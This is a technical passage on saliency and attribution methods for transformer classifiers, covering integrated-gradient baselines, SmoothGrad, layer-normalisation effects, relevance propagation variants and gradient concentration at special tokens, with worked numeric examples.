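A black image can plausibly represent the absence of content in a photograph. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended using a zero vector for every token. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector would represent a word with no importance, but they acknowledged that it is not a valid input. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) still uses the zero baseline, with 50 steps, to find which tokens lead Phi-3 models to label a prompt as an evaluation or a real deployment. It also sets the scores of its own instructions to zero, so the remaining scores may not add up to the full difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline.

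A zero baseline can also make integrated gradients depend on how the input is encoded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* compared two equivalent image classifiers, one of which received shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave different maps for the two classifiers, as did gradient times input. A black-image baseline gave identical maps when the shift was a uniform change in brightness, because black shifted along with the other colours, but the maps differed when the shift was a checkered pattern.

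A similar shift can be made in BERT by adding a vector $m$ to every token vector in the vocabulary and subtracting $m$ from every position vector. Their sums stay the same, so every prediction does too. But gradient times input, computed on the token vector, changes by $g \cdot m$, and integrated gradients from zero can also change. If the baseline is a real token from the vocabulary, its vector shifts with the others and integrated gradients stays the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists the general property that shifting the input, the baseline and the model together leaves integrated gradients unchanged.

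The two obvious candidates for a real baseline token in BERT are [PAD], which fills sequences out to equal length, and [MASK], which replaces the words that BERT has to guess during training. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for [MASK] because the [PAD] embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer [MASK], but because they suspect that training has altered [PAD]. They measured the model's output, which should be near zero for a neutral baseline, on sequences made up entirely of one token or the other. With 50 tokens, it was 0.08 for [MASK] and 0.69 for [PAD]. With one token, it was 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was neutral for very short inputs. This matters for dialogue, where many turns are only a word or two long.

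[MASK] is also an imperfect stand-in for "no word", because BERT learned to treat it as a hidden word that the surrounding text can help identify. BERT's training hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a sequence of only [MASK] tokens is unlike anything in its training. Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions, are a better fit because they train on heavily masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for such a model and describes it as a learned representation of missing information. Even in these models, the points between the [MASK] embedding and a word's embedding are blends that no real input contains. The paper adds that autoregressive models, the type behind most chatbots, have no trained baseline. A dialogue classifier built on one must use zeros or padding instead.

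The choice of baseline can also fix the scores of special tokens in advance. Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a software tutorial, creates its baseline by replacing the words of a film review with [PAD] but keeping [CLS] and [SEP]. The kept tokens are at zero distance from the baseline, so their scores are exactly 0. In the refund conversation, this kind of baseline would make the last [SEP] dark even if the classifier depended on it heavily. That may be reasonable for a developer who wants to divide the prediction among the words alone, but the dark [SEP] would not be evidence of how that token affects the prediction.

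A similar effect occurs inside the network in *LIG* (2026), which uses integrated gradients to measure how much each position contributes to another position's vector within a layer. If the baseline is the receiving position's own vector, that position's contribution to itself is zero by construction, so *LIG* estimates it using the zero baseline instead.

#### Staying close to real words

A straight line between two embeddings passes through points that may be far from any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, argue that gradients at such points reveal little about how the model treats text. Their method builds a bent path instead. At each step, it finds a nearby word in the vocabulary and adjusts that word's vector so that every component keeps moving towards the baseline. For BERT on a set of short film reviews, the average distance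 from the path to the nearest word fell from 0.302 to 0.249 or 0.173, depending on how the method picked the words. Because of the adjustment, most points on the new path still do not match any word.

The bent path makes the integral harder to approximate. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the error by comparing the sum of the scores with the total that completeness requires. For BERT, the median error of Sanyal and Ren's method was 44% on the short reviews and 110% on a set of longer ones. Sinha Roy and Kundu's variant, which starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for a word near each, reduced the errors to 26% and 15%. It needs more computation, and its errors are still well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aimed for.

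It is also doubtful how much the distance from real words matters. Enguehard found that ordinary integrated gradients did better than Sanyal and Ren's version on most measures when both used [MASK] as the baseline. Sinha Roy and Kundu reported gains for their variant, but it changes the baseline to [MASK] as well as bending the path. On the short reviews, they list the same scores for ordinary integrated gradients that Sanyal and Ren had obtained with [PAD]. The new baseline could therefore account for much of the gain.

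Enguehard was concerned about the sentence as a whole. If every word moves from the baseline at once, the blended words may form a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential integrated gradients therefore move one word at a time from [MASK] to its real embedding and leave the others in place. Completeness then holds separately for each word:

$$\text{score of word } i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ replaced by [MASK]})$$

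The scores of different words no longer sum to a specific quantity. The method also needs a separate path for each word, and Enguehard reports that running it with BERT on 2,000 long reviews took about five days on one GPU.

The right-hand side of this formula requires only two runs of the classifier and no gradients. Enguehard's final word scores are these differences multiplied by a common factor, so the integral slowly approximates what a simple masking test computes exactly.

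Masking one word at a time also brings back saturation. Suppose a customer writes "It never came. Never!" and the output is $\min(1, a + b)$, where $a$ and $b$ stand for the two uses of "never" and both equal 1. The gradient is zero for both. Masking either one leaves the output at 1, so the sequential method also scores both zero. Ordinary integrated gradients from zero give each 0.5, because the output rises along the first half of the path and both contribute equally. Moving all the words together produces strange intermediate sentences, but it can detect repeated evidence.

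### Local noise and SmoothGrad

A network built from many non-linear steps can have a slope that changes sharply between neighbouring points even when its output barely changes. The gradient at the exact embedding of "never" may then be a poor guide to the area around it. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced for images in 2017, adds random noise to the input several times and averages the gradients:

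$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

With enough samples, SmoothGrad's score is the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, whose output at each point is an average over the surrounding points. The score can depend heavily on the noise level $\sigma$, which sets the width of the blur. For the saturated function above, at $x = 2$, the score is practically 0 when $\sigma = 0.1$. It is about 0.16 when $\sigma = 1$, because about 16% of the noisy copies fall below $x = 1$, where the slope is 1. The method doesn't determine which score is better, and it has no completeness property that would offer a check.

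Noise also adds up across an embedding's components. With 768 components, the noise vector is typically about 28 times $\sigma$ in length, so noise that looks small in each component can move an embedding far from its word. The objection to blended embeddings in integrated gradients therefore applies here too. If the map shows gradient norms, the order of averaging also matters. The formula averages the vectors before taking the length, so two gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel to 0. Averaging the lengths instead would give 1, reflecting the output's sensitivity at both points.

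SmoothGrad can be applied to scores other than plain gradients. Its averaging can reduce random variation in a score, but it cannot remove an error that every sample shares. In the experiments with shifted images, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* found that smoothed gradients were the same for both networks, while smoothed gradient times input and smoothed integrated gradients with a zero baseline still differed.

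There is little evidence that it helps with text. *GrAInS* (2025) uses gradient scores to find influential tokens and then steers a model by changing its hidden states. It compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and found integrated gradients the most reliable for steering. This does not establish which method best explains a classifier.

### Normalisation

Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size, which makes the output depend on a vector's direction much more than on its length. A function of two components shows what this does to gradients:

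$$f(x) = \frac{w \cdot x}{|x|}, \qquad w = (1, 0), \quad x = (3, 4)$$

The length of $x$ is 5, so $f(x) = 3/5 = 0.6$. The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{w}{|x|} - \frac{(w \cdot x)\, x}{|x|^3} = (0.2,\, 0) - \frac{3\,(3, 4)}{125} = (0.128,\, -0.096)$$

Gradient times input is $0.128 \times 3 - 0.096 \times 4 = 0$, even though the output is 0.6 and depends entirely on $x$. The result is zero because gradient times input measures how $f$ changes as $x$ is scaled up or down, and scaling $x$ has no effect on $f$.

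If $x$ is shrunk tenfold to (0.3, 0.4), the output is still 0.6, but the gradient becomes (1.28, −0.96) and its norm rises from 0.16 to 1.6. This happens because a step of fixed size turns a short vector further than a long one. So if two tokens are equally important to the label, one can still have a larger gradient norm, and look brighter on the map, only because its vector is shorter at the point where the network normalises it.

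#### What this means for BERT's embeddings

Let $h = t + p + s$ be the sum of the token, position and segment vectors that BERT normalises before its first layer. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the normalisation removes any positive factor $c$, so $F(ch) = F(h)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

$$g \cdot h = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad g \cdot t = -(g \cdot p + g \cdot s)$$

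where $g$ is the gradient at that position. This is a derivation from BERT's design, and it holds for every token, whatever the classifier has learned.

The first equation confirms that gradient times input on the summed embedding is zero. The second shows that if the token vector for "never" scores 0.2, its position and segment vectors together score −0.2. The logit would rise if the token vector grew relative to the other two, and it would rise just as fast if the other two shrank. The score therefore describes the effect of the balance between a word and its place in the sequence, and may be a poor guide to what would happen if the customer had not written "never".

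Integrated gradients have the same problem if they start from zero and scale the whole sum. Every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of $h$, so the gradient at each point is again at right angles to $h$, and each token scores zero. The output changes only in a tiny interval next to zero, where the small constant matters, and fifty evenly spaced steps will miss it. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output between the baseline and the input would reveal the mistake. One way to avoid it is to start after this first normalisation, as Seldon does by using the output of the embedding layer in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

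Normalisation may also explain a failure of integrated gradients on large language models. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients from a zero baseline gave too much influence to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. The paper found that the gradients were very large near the baseline, where the inputs are least like real text, so this part of the path dominated the average. Normalisation would be expected to have this effect, since it makes gradients about ten times as large for vectors a tenth as long. The paper concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models. *GrAInS* judged them more favourably, but only in comparison with other gradient methods and for a different task.

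### Conservation and relevance propagation

Another family of corrections changes the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. The amount that reaches each activation is its relevance. Each layer must pass on as much relevance as it receives, so the scores of the input tokens add up to the output. This requirement is called conservation.

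For a weighted sum, the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit computes $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$ and has a relevance of 5, the first input gets 3 and the second gets 2. In a linear network without constant terms, the rule gives the same result as gradient times input and as measuring the effect of setting each input to zero. Transformers depart from this case at two points in particular.

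#### Where gradient times input loses or gains relevance

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, treated gradient times input as a form of relevance propagation and checked whether each part of a transformer conserves the total. For layer normalisation with input $x$ and output $y$, they proved that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

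where $R$ is relevance and $\varepsilon$ is the small constant. The usual BERT software sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$, so almost none of the total survives. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the sum is exactly zero, in agreement with the derivation for BERT's embeddings. Their text describes averages over tokens, whereas BERT averages over the components of one vector, but the algebra is the same.

Only the total collapses. Individual components can still have large positive and negative scores, like the 0.384 and −0.384 that cancelled in the example. A map therefore isn't necessarily blank, but its scores no longer represent shares of the output.

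Attention has a different fault because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For a simple product $ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, gradient times input gives 6 to $a$ and 6 to $b$, which is 12 in total for an output of 6. In an attention head, the vectors at the other positions are one factor and the attention weights are the other. Let $x$ be the vectors that supply the content, $x'$ the vectors that produce the queries, $y$ the output, and $q$ the match scores before the softmax. Assuming that the match scores and the content vectors average to zero under the attention weights, Ali and colleagues showed that

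$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2 \sum_j \text{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The last term is the error, which depends on whether positions with high match scores also tend to hold content that pushes the output in a particular direction. Some covariance is likely because the network computes the match scores from the same vectors. A head can have too much or too little influence on the map, depending on the sign of the covariance.

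#### Holding parts of the network constant

Ali and colleagues propose treating the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Each step is then linear, and gradient times input conserves relevance except for small losses, probably to constant terms. In code, this means telling the software not to differentiate those two quantities. The forward pass and the prediction stay the same.

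In the two-component example, holding $|x|$ at 5 turns the function into $f(x) = x_1/5$. The gradient is (0.2, 0), so gradient times input gives 0.6 to the first component and 0 to the second. The correction makes these scores add up to the output by ignoring the second component's effect on $|x|$. Setting that component to zero would reduce $|x|$ from 5 to 3 and raise the output from 0.6 to 1.

Holding attention weights fixed has the same drawback. A token can matter because the model copies information from it, or because it affects which tokens the model attends to. Suppose the "Customer" label helps [CLS] attend to the complaint and ignore the apology. The corrected map omits this effect and scores the label only on the content that attention heads copy from its position.

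Despite this omission, the corrected scores did better than ordinary gradient times input on all seven text data sets that Ali and colleagues tested, two of which came from dialogue. The normalisation rule produced most of the gain. These results suggest that distorted totals were a bigger problem in practice than the missing attention effects, at least for classifying sentiment, emotion and hate speech.

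#### AttnLRP and its successors

Achtibat and colleagues objected in 2024 that a faithful explanation should not leave out the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so if $ab = 6$, each factor gets 3. In an attention head, half of the relevance goes to the content and the other half goes to the attention weights, then through the softmax to the queries and keys. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that gradient times input already gives the same softmax rule. A program can therefore compute AttnLRP as gradient times input by changing only the rules for products, normalisation and activation functions.

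Equal division has a flaw when there are more than two factors. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate it with $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$:

| Order of calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The product is the same however the multiplication is grouped, but the scores depend on the grouping the programmer chose. This violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks with identical outputs for every input get identical explanations. Plain gradients and integrated gradients meet the requirement, as does SmoothGrad, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). Sundararajan and colleagues had already shown that older forms of relevance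 propagation fail it. In small networks whose attention had no softmax, You and colleagues confirmed the problem. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents the regrouping, so they say only that a violation is possible there.

They also compared both approaches with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT's input. The simpler rules from Ali et al. agreed with the removal test better than AttnLRP did, although AttnLRP had done better on other tests. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers. You et al. suggest two reasons. When attention is spread evenly by default, the softmax rule can assign relevance to positions that contributed no evidence. And when match scores are large but similar, the local slope poorly predicts the effect of removing a token.

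Agreement with removal is a limited standard, however. Setting any factor in $2 \times 3 \times 4$ to zero changes the output by 24, so the three effects add up to 72, not 24. Removal also misses repeated evidence, as the two uses of "never" showed. A method that divides the output among the inputs must disagree with removal in such cases.

Later work has mostly varied the same few decisions. *Playing the network backward* (2026) groups the rules for image transformers by whether relevance passes through the attention weights. DAVE (2026) holds the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed, as Ali and colleagues did, while AttnLRP does not fix the attention weights. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, sends relevance through the softmax and the attention products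 but passes it unchanged through normalisation layers, so it too leaves out how each component affects the scale of the others.

*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the need for a separate implementation for each new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, applies rules to the individual operations recorded during the forward pass, such as additions and multiplications, so the same rules work for any network built from them. But the choice of rule for each operation is open to dispute. For an addition $a + b$, DynamicLRP divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of $a$ and $b$. If the sum is $3 + (-2) = 1$ and has a relevance of 1, the two terms get 0.6 and 0.4. These scores add up to the correct total and stay small, but the second term gets a positive score even though it reduced the sum. Every residual connection is an addition, so this choice comes up throughout a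 transformer.

### The shared part of the logits

A map can be free of all these problems and still explain the wrong quantity. The cause is the shared component that Srinivas and Fleuret identified, a function $u(x)$ added to every logit, which cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s_c + u}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + u}} = \frac{e^{u}\, e^{s_c}}{e^{u} \sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The gradient of each logit, however, becomes $\nabla s_c + \nabla u$.

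Completeness does not prevent this problem. Suppose that, between the baseline and the refund conversation, the escalation logit rises from 0 to 5 and the other logit rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients of the escalation logit correctly add up to 5. But the two logits share a rise of 3, which does not affect the label, so only the remaining 2 favours escalation. Relevance propagation has the same weakness if it starts from a single logit, because it distributes the shared part along with the rest.

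Further training would not remove the part that all the class scores share. In the altered image classifier from *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, training would update the original weights exactly as before and leave the distortion in place.

As with plain gradients, explaining the difference between two logits removes the shared part. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, subtracting one logit's map from the other's gives the map for the difference, provided both maps use the same baseline. Ali and colleagues explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs when looking for gender bias in a sentiment classifier, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* uses the difference between the logits for "Evaluation" and "Deployment". With more than two labels, the result depends on which alternative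 the developer picks, since a token that separates "escalate" from "close" may not separate "escalate" from "follow up".

Probabilities remove the shared part without requiring a choice of alternative, and Seldon's tutorial uses them. They flatten out as the classifier becomes confident, though, which brings back saturation. Integrated gradients can handle the flat region, but they rely heavily on the steep one. Suppose the logit difference rises evenly from 0 at the baseline to 6 at the real conversation. The first third of the path raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, about 77% of the total rise, so the map depends mostly on gradients near the baseline, where the embeddings look least like real text. If the output is the logit difference instead, each third of the path contributes equally.

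The choice of output also affects tests of a saliency map. A common test deletes the highest-scoring parts of the input and measures how far the output falls. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that a fall in a single logit may come from the part shared by all the logits, and they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

The same ambiguity can arise inside the network, because attention also uses a softmax. Adding a constant to all of a position's match scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, and the bias in BERT's key vectors has exactly this effect. But AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by the match scores themselves. If two match scores are 1 and 0, and their attention weights have relevances of 1 and 0, the rule gives the scores relevances of 0.27 and 0. Raising both scores by 1 changes these relevances to 0.54 and −0.27, even though the attention weights stay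 the same. Taking the difference between output logits doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the shift occurs many layers earlier. It also doesn't help with normalisation, because gradient times input on BERT's summed embeddings is zero for each logit and therefore for their difference.

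## Why gradients concentrate at the position the classifier reads

Every gradient-based score comes from a backward pass that runs from the logit down through the layers to the embeddings. In a BERT classifier, the pass enters the network only at [CLS], because the label is computed from the final hidden state at that position alone. [CLS] therefore has most of the gradient near the top of the network. The amount of this concentration that remains at the embeddings, where the saliency scores are computed, depends on what the network has learned.

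### The backward pass from [CLS]

The escalation logit is a weighted sum of the components of one vector:

$$s = w \cdot h^{(12)}_{\text{[CLS]}} + b$$

The gradient with respect to this final hidden state is $w$. The gradient with respect to the final hidden state at "never", or at any of the other 17 positions, is exactly zero, because those vectors don't appear in the formula.

A position with zero gradient here can still hold relevant information. *NormXLogit* (2024) scores tokens by applying the classification layer to each position's final hidden state, on the theory that fine-tuning makes [CLS] resemble the tokens that matter most. This may well identify the right tokens, but the vectors it examines have no effect on the prediction.

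One layer down, the hidden states from layer 11 affect the logit only through layer 12's calculation at [CLS]. The residual connection carries the gradient straight back to [CLS], apart from the rescaling that layer normalisation adds. The other positions get theirs through attention. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, give the exact rule for the value vectors in one attention head. They derive it for the training loss, but it holds for a logit too:

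$$\nabla_{v_j} s = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at the head's output for position $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from $i$ to $j$. In the top layer, only [CLS] has a nonzero $g_i$, so the sum has one term. If the attention weight from [CLS] is 0.6 to the last [SEP] and 0.1 to "never", the gradient at the value vector of [SEP] is six times as long as the one at the value vector of "never".

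Some gradient also reaches position $j$ through its key, which helps to set the attention weights. The gradient with respect to the match score between [CLS] and $j$ is

$$\alpha_{\text{[CLS]}j}\; g_{\text{[CLS]}} \cdot (v_j - o_{\text{[CLS]}})$$

where $o_{\text{[CLS]}}$ is the head's output. This contains the attention weight as well, so a position that [CLS] ignores in every head of the top layer gets almost no gradient there.

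The rule for value vectors doesn't contain $v_j$ itself. If a head gives most of its attention to a separator whose value vector is nearly zero, this attention sink adds almost nothing to the head's output. It still gets most of the gradient, because any change to its value vector would enter the output at the same high weight. This may be common in BERT, because *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that over half the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], and that changing this attention has little effect on the output.

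Further down, the routes multiply. "Never" can affect "came" in layer 11, and "came" can affect [CLS] in layer 12. A toy network shows what this does to the lead of [CLS]. Suppose that each hidden state is a single number and that each layer adds to it the plain average of all the hidden states. Going down one layer, every position keeps its own gradient and gains an equal portion of the total, so the total doubles. With $n$ tokens, the share of [CLS] after $L$ layers is

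$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1}{2^L}$$

For the 19 tokens of the refund conversation, [CLS] has 100% of the gradient at the top, 53% one layer down and 29% two layers down. At the embeddings, after 12 layers, it has 5.3%, almost the same as every other token. If attention adds only a tenth as much at each layer, the 2 in the formula becomes 1.1, and [CLS] still has 35% at the embeddings. The readout position must dominate near the top, but whether it dominates the saliency map depends on how strongly the layers mix information. Real layers also attend unevenly and produce gradients that partly cancel.

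### Average pooling and decoders

If the classifier averages the final hidden states instead, the logit is $w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$, and its gradient with respect to each $h_i$ is $w/n$. A map of gradient norms at that layer would therefore be uniform.

In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) averaged BERT's hidden states at a chosen layer, leaving out [CLS] and padding, and trained a small model on the average to find out what the layer encodes. Averaging gives every included position the same gradient. They scored each token by multiplying this gradient by the token's hidden state, so the scores differed only because the hidden states did. When the small model estimated sentence length, [SEP] and the full stop scored highest in the upper layers, which shows that a special token can score high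 even when the readout gives it no more weight than other tokens.

Below the layer that the classifier averages, attention makes the gradients unequal again, because a position that many others attend to receives gradient from all of them. Even a [CLS] token excluded from the average can receive gradient this way.

In a decoder that produces its label from the last token, all the gradient starts at the end of the conversation. It can only move towards the beginning, because the causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. The table compares the three designs in the three-token toy network, giving the percentages of the gradient at the first, second and third token. In the decoder, each layer adds to each position the average of that position and all earlier ones.

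| Layers below the readout | Encoder, label from first token | Encoder, average pooling | Decoder, label from last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 33, 33, 33 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 1 | 67, 17, 17 | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 17, 67 |
| 2 | 50, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33 | 32, 24, 44 |
| 3 | 42, 29, 29 | 33, 33, 33 | 45, 25, 30 |

After three layers, the toy decoder's first token has a larger gradient than its last, even though the classifier predicts the label from the last token. Every later position can attend to the first token, so gradient flows back to it from all of them. The toy decoder spreads attention evenly, whereas real decoders often give the first token much more than an even share.

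Chen and colleagues measured this in several open-weight decoders, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first token's gradient, measured where the normalised vectors enter the attention calculation, was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value vectors, as expected from the rule above.

This result can't be used to predict saliency maps. Chen and colleagues differentiated the training loss, which depends on the model's predictions at every position, rather than a score from the last position alone. They also summed the gradient vectors over a batch of texts before taking lengths, which favours a position whose gradients point the same way across texts. And in the smaller models they trained themselves, most of the excess gradient never reached the residual stream. The first token's hidden state vector is extremely long in these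 models, so normalisation greatly weakens its gradient. In most layers, the gradient in the residual stream changed only slightly across the attention step.

### Measurements in BERT

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) measured how strongly BERT's hidden states depend on each input embedding. Each input token's share of a hidden state was the norm of its gradient divided by the sum of these norms over all input tokens. The texts were 408 sentence pairs averaging 58 tokens, so an equal share would be about 1.7%. The median share for a hidden state's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. This puts BERT between the two versions of the toy network, at least for a typical token.

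[CLS] started higher, with over 40% coming from its own embedding after layer 1, and that share fell sharply at layer 4. Most of its context came from around the first [SEP], especially the tokens directly before and after it. Brunner and colleagues attributed this to one of BERT's original training tasks, in which it used [CLS] to predict whether the second text followed the first. They studied BERT before fine-tuning, so in a classifier trained on escalation labels, the context might come from elsewhere.

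Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, then compared these gradient shares with attention weights. Within a single layer, the two had a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of the heads. They no longer matched when the gradients were traced back to the original tokens. Heads in early layers attended mostly to earlier positions and heads in later layers to later ones, but they depended much more evenly on the original input. A developer who sees [CLS] attending to a separator in the top layer therefore can't conclude that the separator will be bright in the map.

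Neither study looked at the logit of a fine-tuned classifier. Wu and Ong (2021) did in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, using classifiers for four sets of reviews and tweets. For one set of film reviews, they ranked the tokens that appeared at least five times by average score. "Mess", "disturbing" and "slick" were the top three for both gradient norms and gradient times input. [CLS] appears in every review, so either they left it out or it scored lower on average than these words. They don't say which, and they don't report the share of special tokens.

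There are few direct measurements of how a fine-tuned classifier's input gradient divides between special tokens, punctuation and words, and these studies don't show that special tokens always rank first. Gradient norms can still distinguish one word from another. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) used them because Bastings and colleagues had found them the most faithful method for locating planted words in BERT.

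Developers can measure how the gradient is divided among groups of tokens in their own classifier by averaging each group's share of the gradient norm over a few hundred conversations and comparing it with the group's share of the tokens. In the refund conversation, [CLS] and the two [SEP]s are 3 of the 19 tokens, so an even share for them would be 16% of the gradient norm.

### Input embeddings and hidden states

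A bright [CLS] in a saliency map reflects a large gradient at its input embedding, which is different from a large gradient at its hidden state in layer 6. The input embedding is the same vector in every conversation, because the token, position and segment of [CLS] never change. So it can't by itself explain why two conversations get different labels, however large its gradient.

Suppose the logit were a product $cx$, where $c$ comes from [CLS] and $x$ comes from the words. Let $c$ always be 0.1, and let $x$ be 30 in the refund conversation and −30 in a friendly one, so the logits are 3 and −3. The gradient with respect to $c$ equals $x$, so it changes only because the words do, from 30 in the refund conversation to −30 in the friendly one. The gradient with respect to $x$ equals $c$, which is 0.1 in both. [CLS] is therefore 300 times as bright as the words in the saliency map, even though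 the words account for the whole difference between the labels.

The argument is weaker for [SEP]. Its token vector is constant, but its position depends on the length of the text before it, so its embedding encodes where a turn ends.

After the first layer, the hidden state at [CLS], unlike the input embedding there, can differ between conversations, and by the last layer it has to contain everything the label depends on. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, demonstrated this contrast with a masking method. They trained a small network to replace as many of a classifier's vectors as possible with a learned filler vector while keeping the output nearly the same. They treated the vectors it had to keep as important. They applied the method to the input embeddings and, separately, to the hidden states.

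In a BERT sentiment classifier, the method could replace the embeddings of [CLS] and [SEP], but their hidden states were the most important of any token type. The final hidden state at [CLS] ranked first 99% of the time, as expected, because the classifier predicts the label from it. In question answering, separators and punctuation also mattered as inputs, which De Cao and colleagues explain by their role in marking sentence boundaries. A dialogue classifier also has to track boundaries, so separators may matter more as inputs there than they do in film reviews.

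For decoders, the causal mask extends the constant-input argument to every layer. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never brings the first token information from other tokens. If every conversation starts with the same beginning-of-sequence token or the same system prompt, the hidden states at those positions are the same in every conversation, at every layer. A large gradient at such a position can't mean that the model has stored a summary of the conversation there.

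An end-of-turn token can attend to all the text before it. If the refund conversation went through a decoder, the [SEP] after "came." could hold a summary of the customer's complaint but nothing about the agent's later apology. The final [SEP] could summarise both. The mask alone doesn't determine whether a model uses these positions this way, so checking would require looking at the model's internals.

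### Mapping hidden-layer scores back to words

Since the hidden states contain the conversation's content, one could compute saliency there instead of at the embeddings. But the result is hard to display, because a score for the hidden state at [CLS] doesn't show which words the information came from.

In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) tried to solve this with the language-model head, the part of the model that predicts masked words. Their method multiplies the gradient by the hidden state at each position of a chosen layer to get a score for that position. It then applies the head to each hidden state, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and divides the position's score among those tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the hidden state at [CLS] scores 2.0 and the head gives "never" a probability of 0.3 and "refund"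 0.1, then "never" gains 0.6 and "refund" gains 0.2. The method discards the amounts for tokens that aren't in the conversation, adds up each remaining token's amounts over all positions, and sets negative totals to zero.

Hou and Castanon tested the method on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, by revealing each text's tokens from most to least important and recording the classifier's accuracy as they were added. On short film reviews, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.867 for layer 7, compared with 0.797 for the same gradient score at the embeddings and 0.748 for a random order. On news topics, layer 6 scored 0.895 and the embeddings 0.853. Integrated gradients scored 0.897, about the same as layer 6. Layers 6 and 7 scored best on these same tests, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Hou and Castanon think the method works because it leaves out the early layers, which deal more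 with word order and grammar than with the task.

The decoding step is hard to justify as a way of tracing information to its source. The head was trained to predict which word belongs at a position, and a word can be a good prediction without having supplied any of the information there. The head was also trained only on the final layer, so applying it to layer 7 assumes that all layers encode words in the same way. Decoding is hardest to justify for special tokens, because BERT's training never masks [CLS] or [SEP], so the head was never trained to decode the hidden states that matter most.

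The method gives one score to each distinct token, so if the customer and the agent in a dialogue both say "never", the map can't show whose "never" mattered.

Other methods skip the decoding. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a method for decoders that takes the gradient at the last position's attention output and uses it to weight the value vectors in several layers. It then credits each score to the token at the value vector's position. This treats a value vector in a late layer as if it still represented its own token. In BERT, at least, the median gradient share of a hidden state's own token was only about a tenth by the last layer.

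### Showing or hiding special tokens

Many papers remove special tokens before ranking the rest. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021) combines attention weights with their gradients, then sets the scores of [CLS], [SEP] and padding to minus infinity because these tokens "cannot provide for good explanations". *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also excludes punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise.

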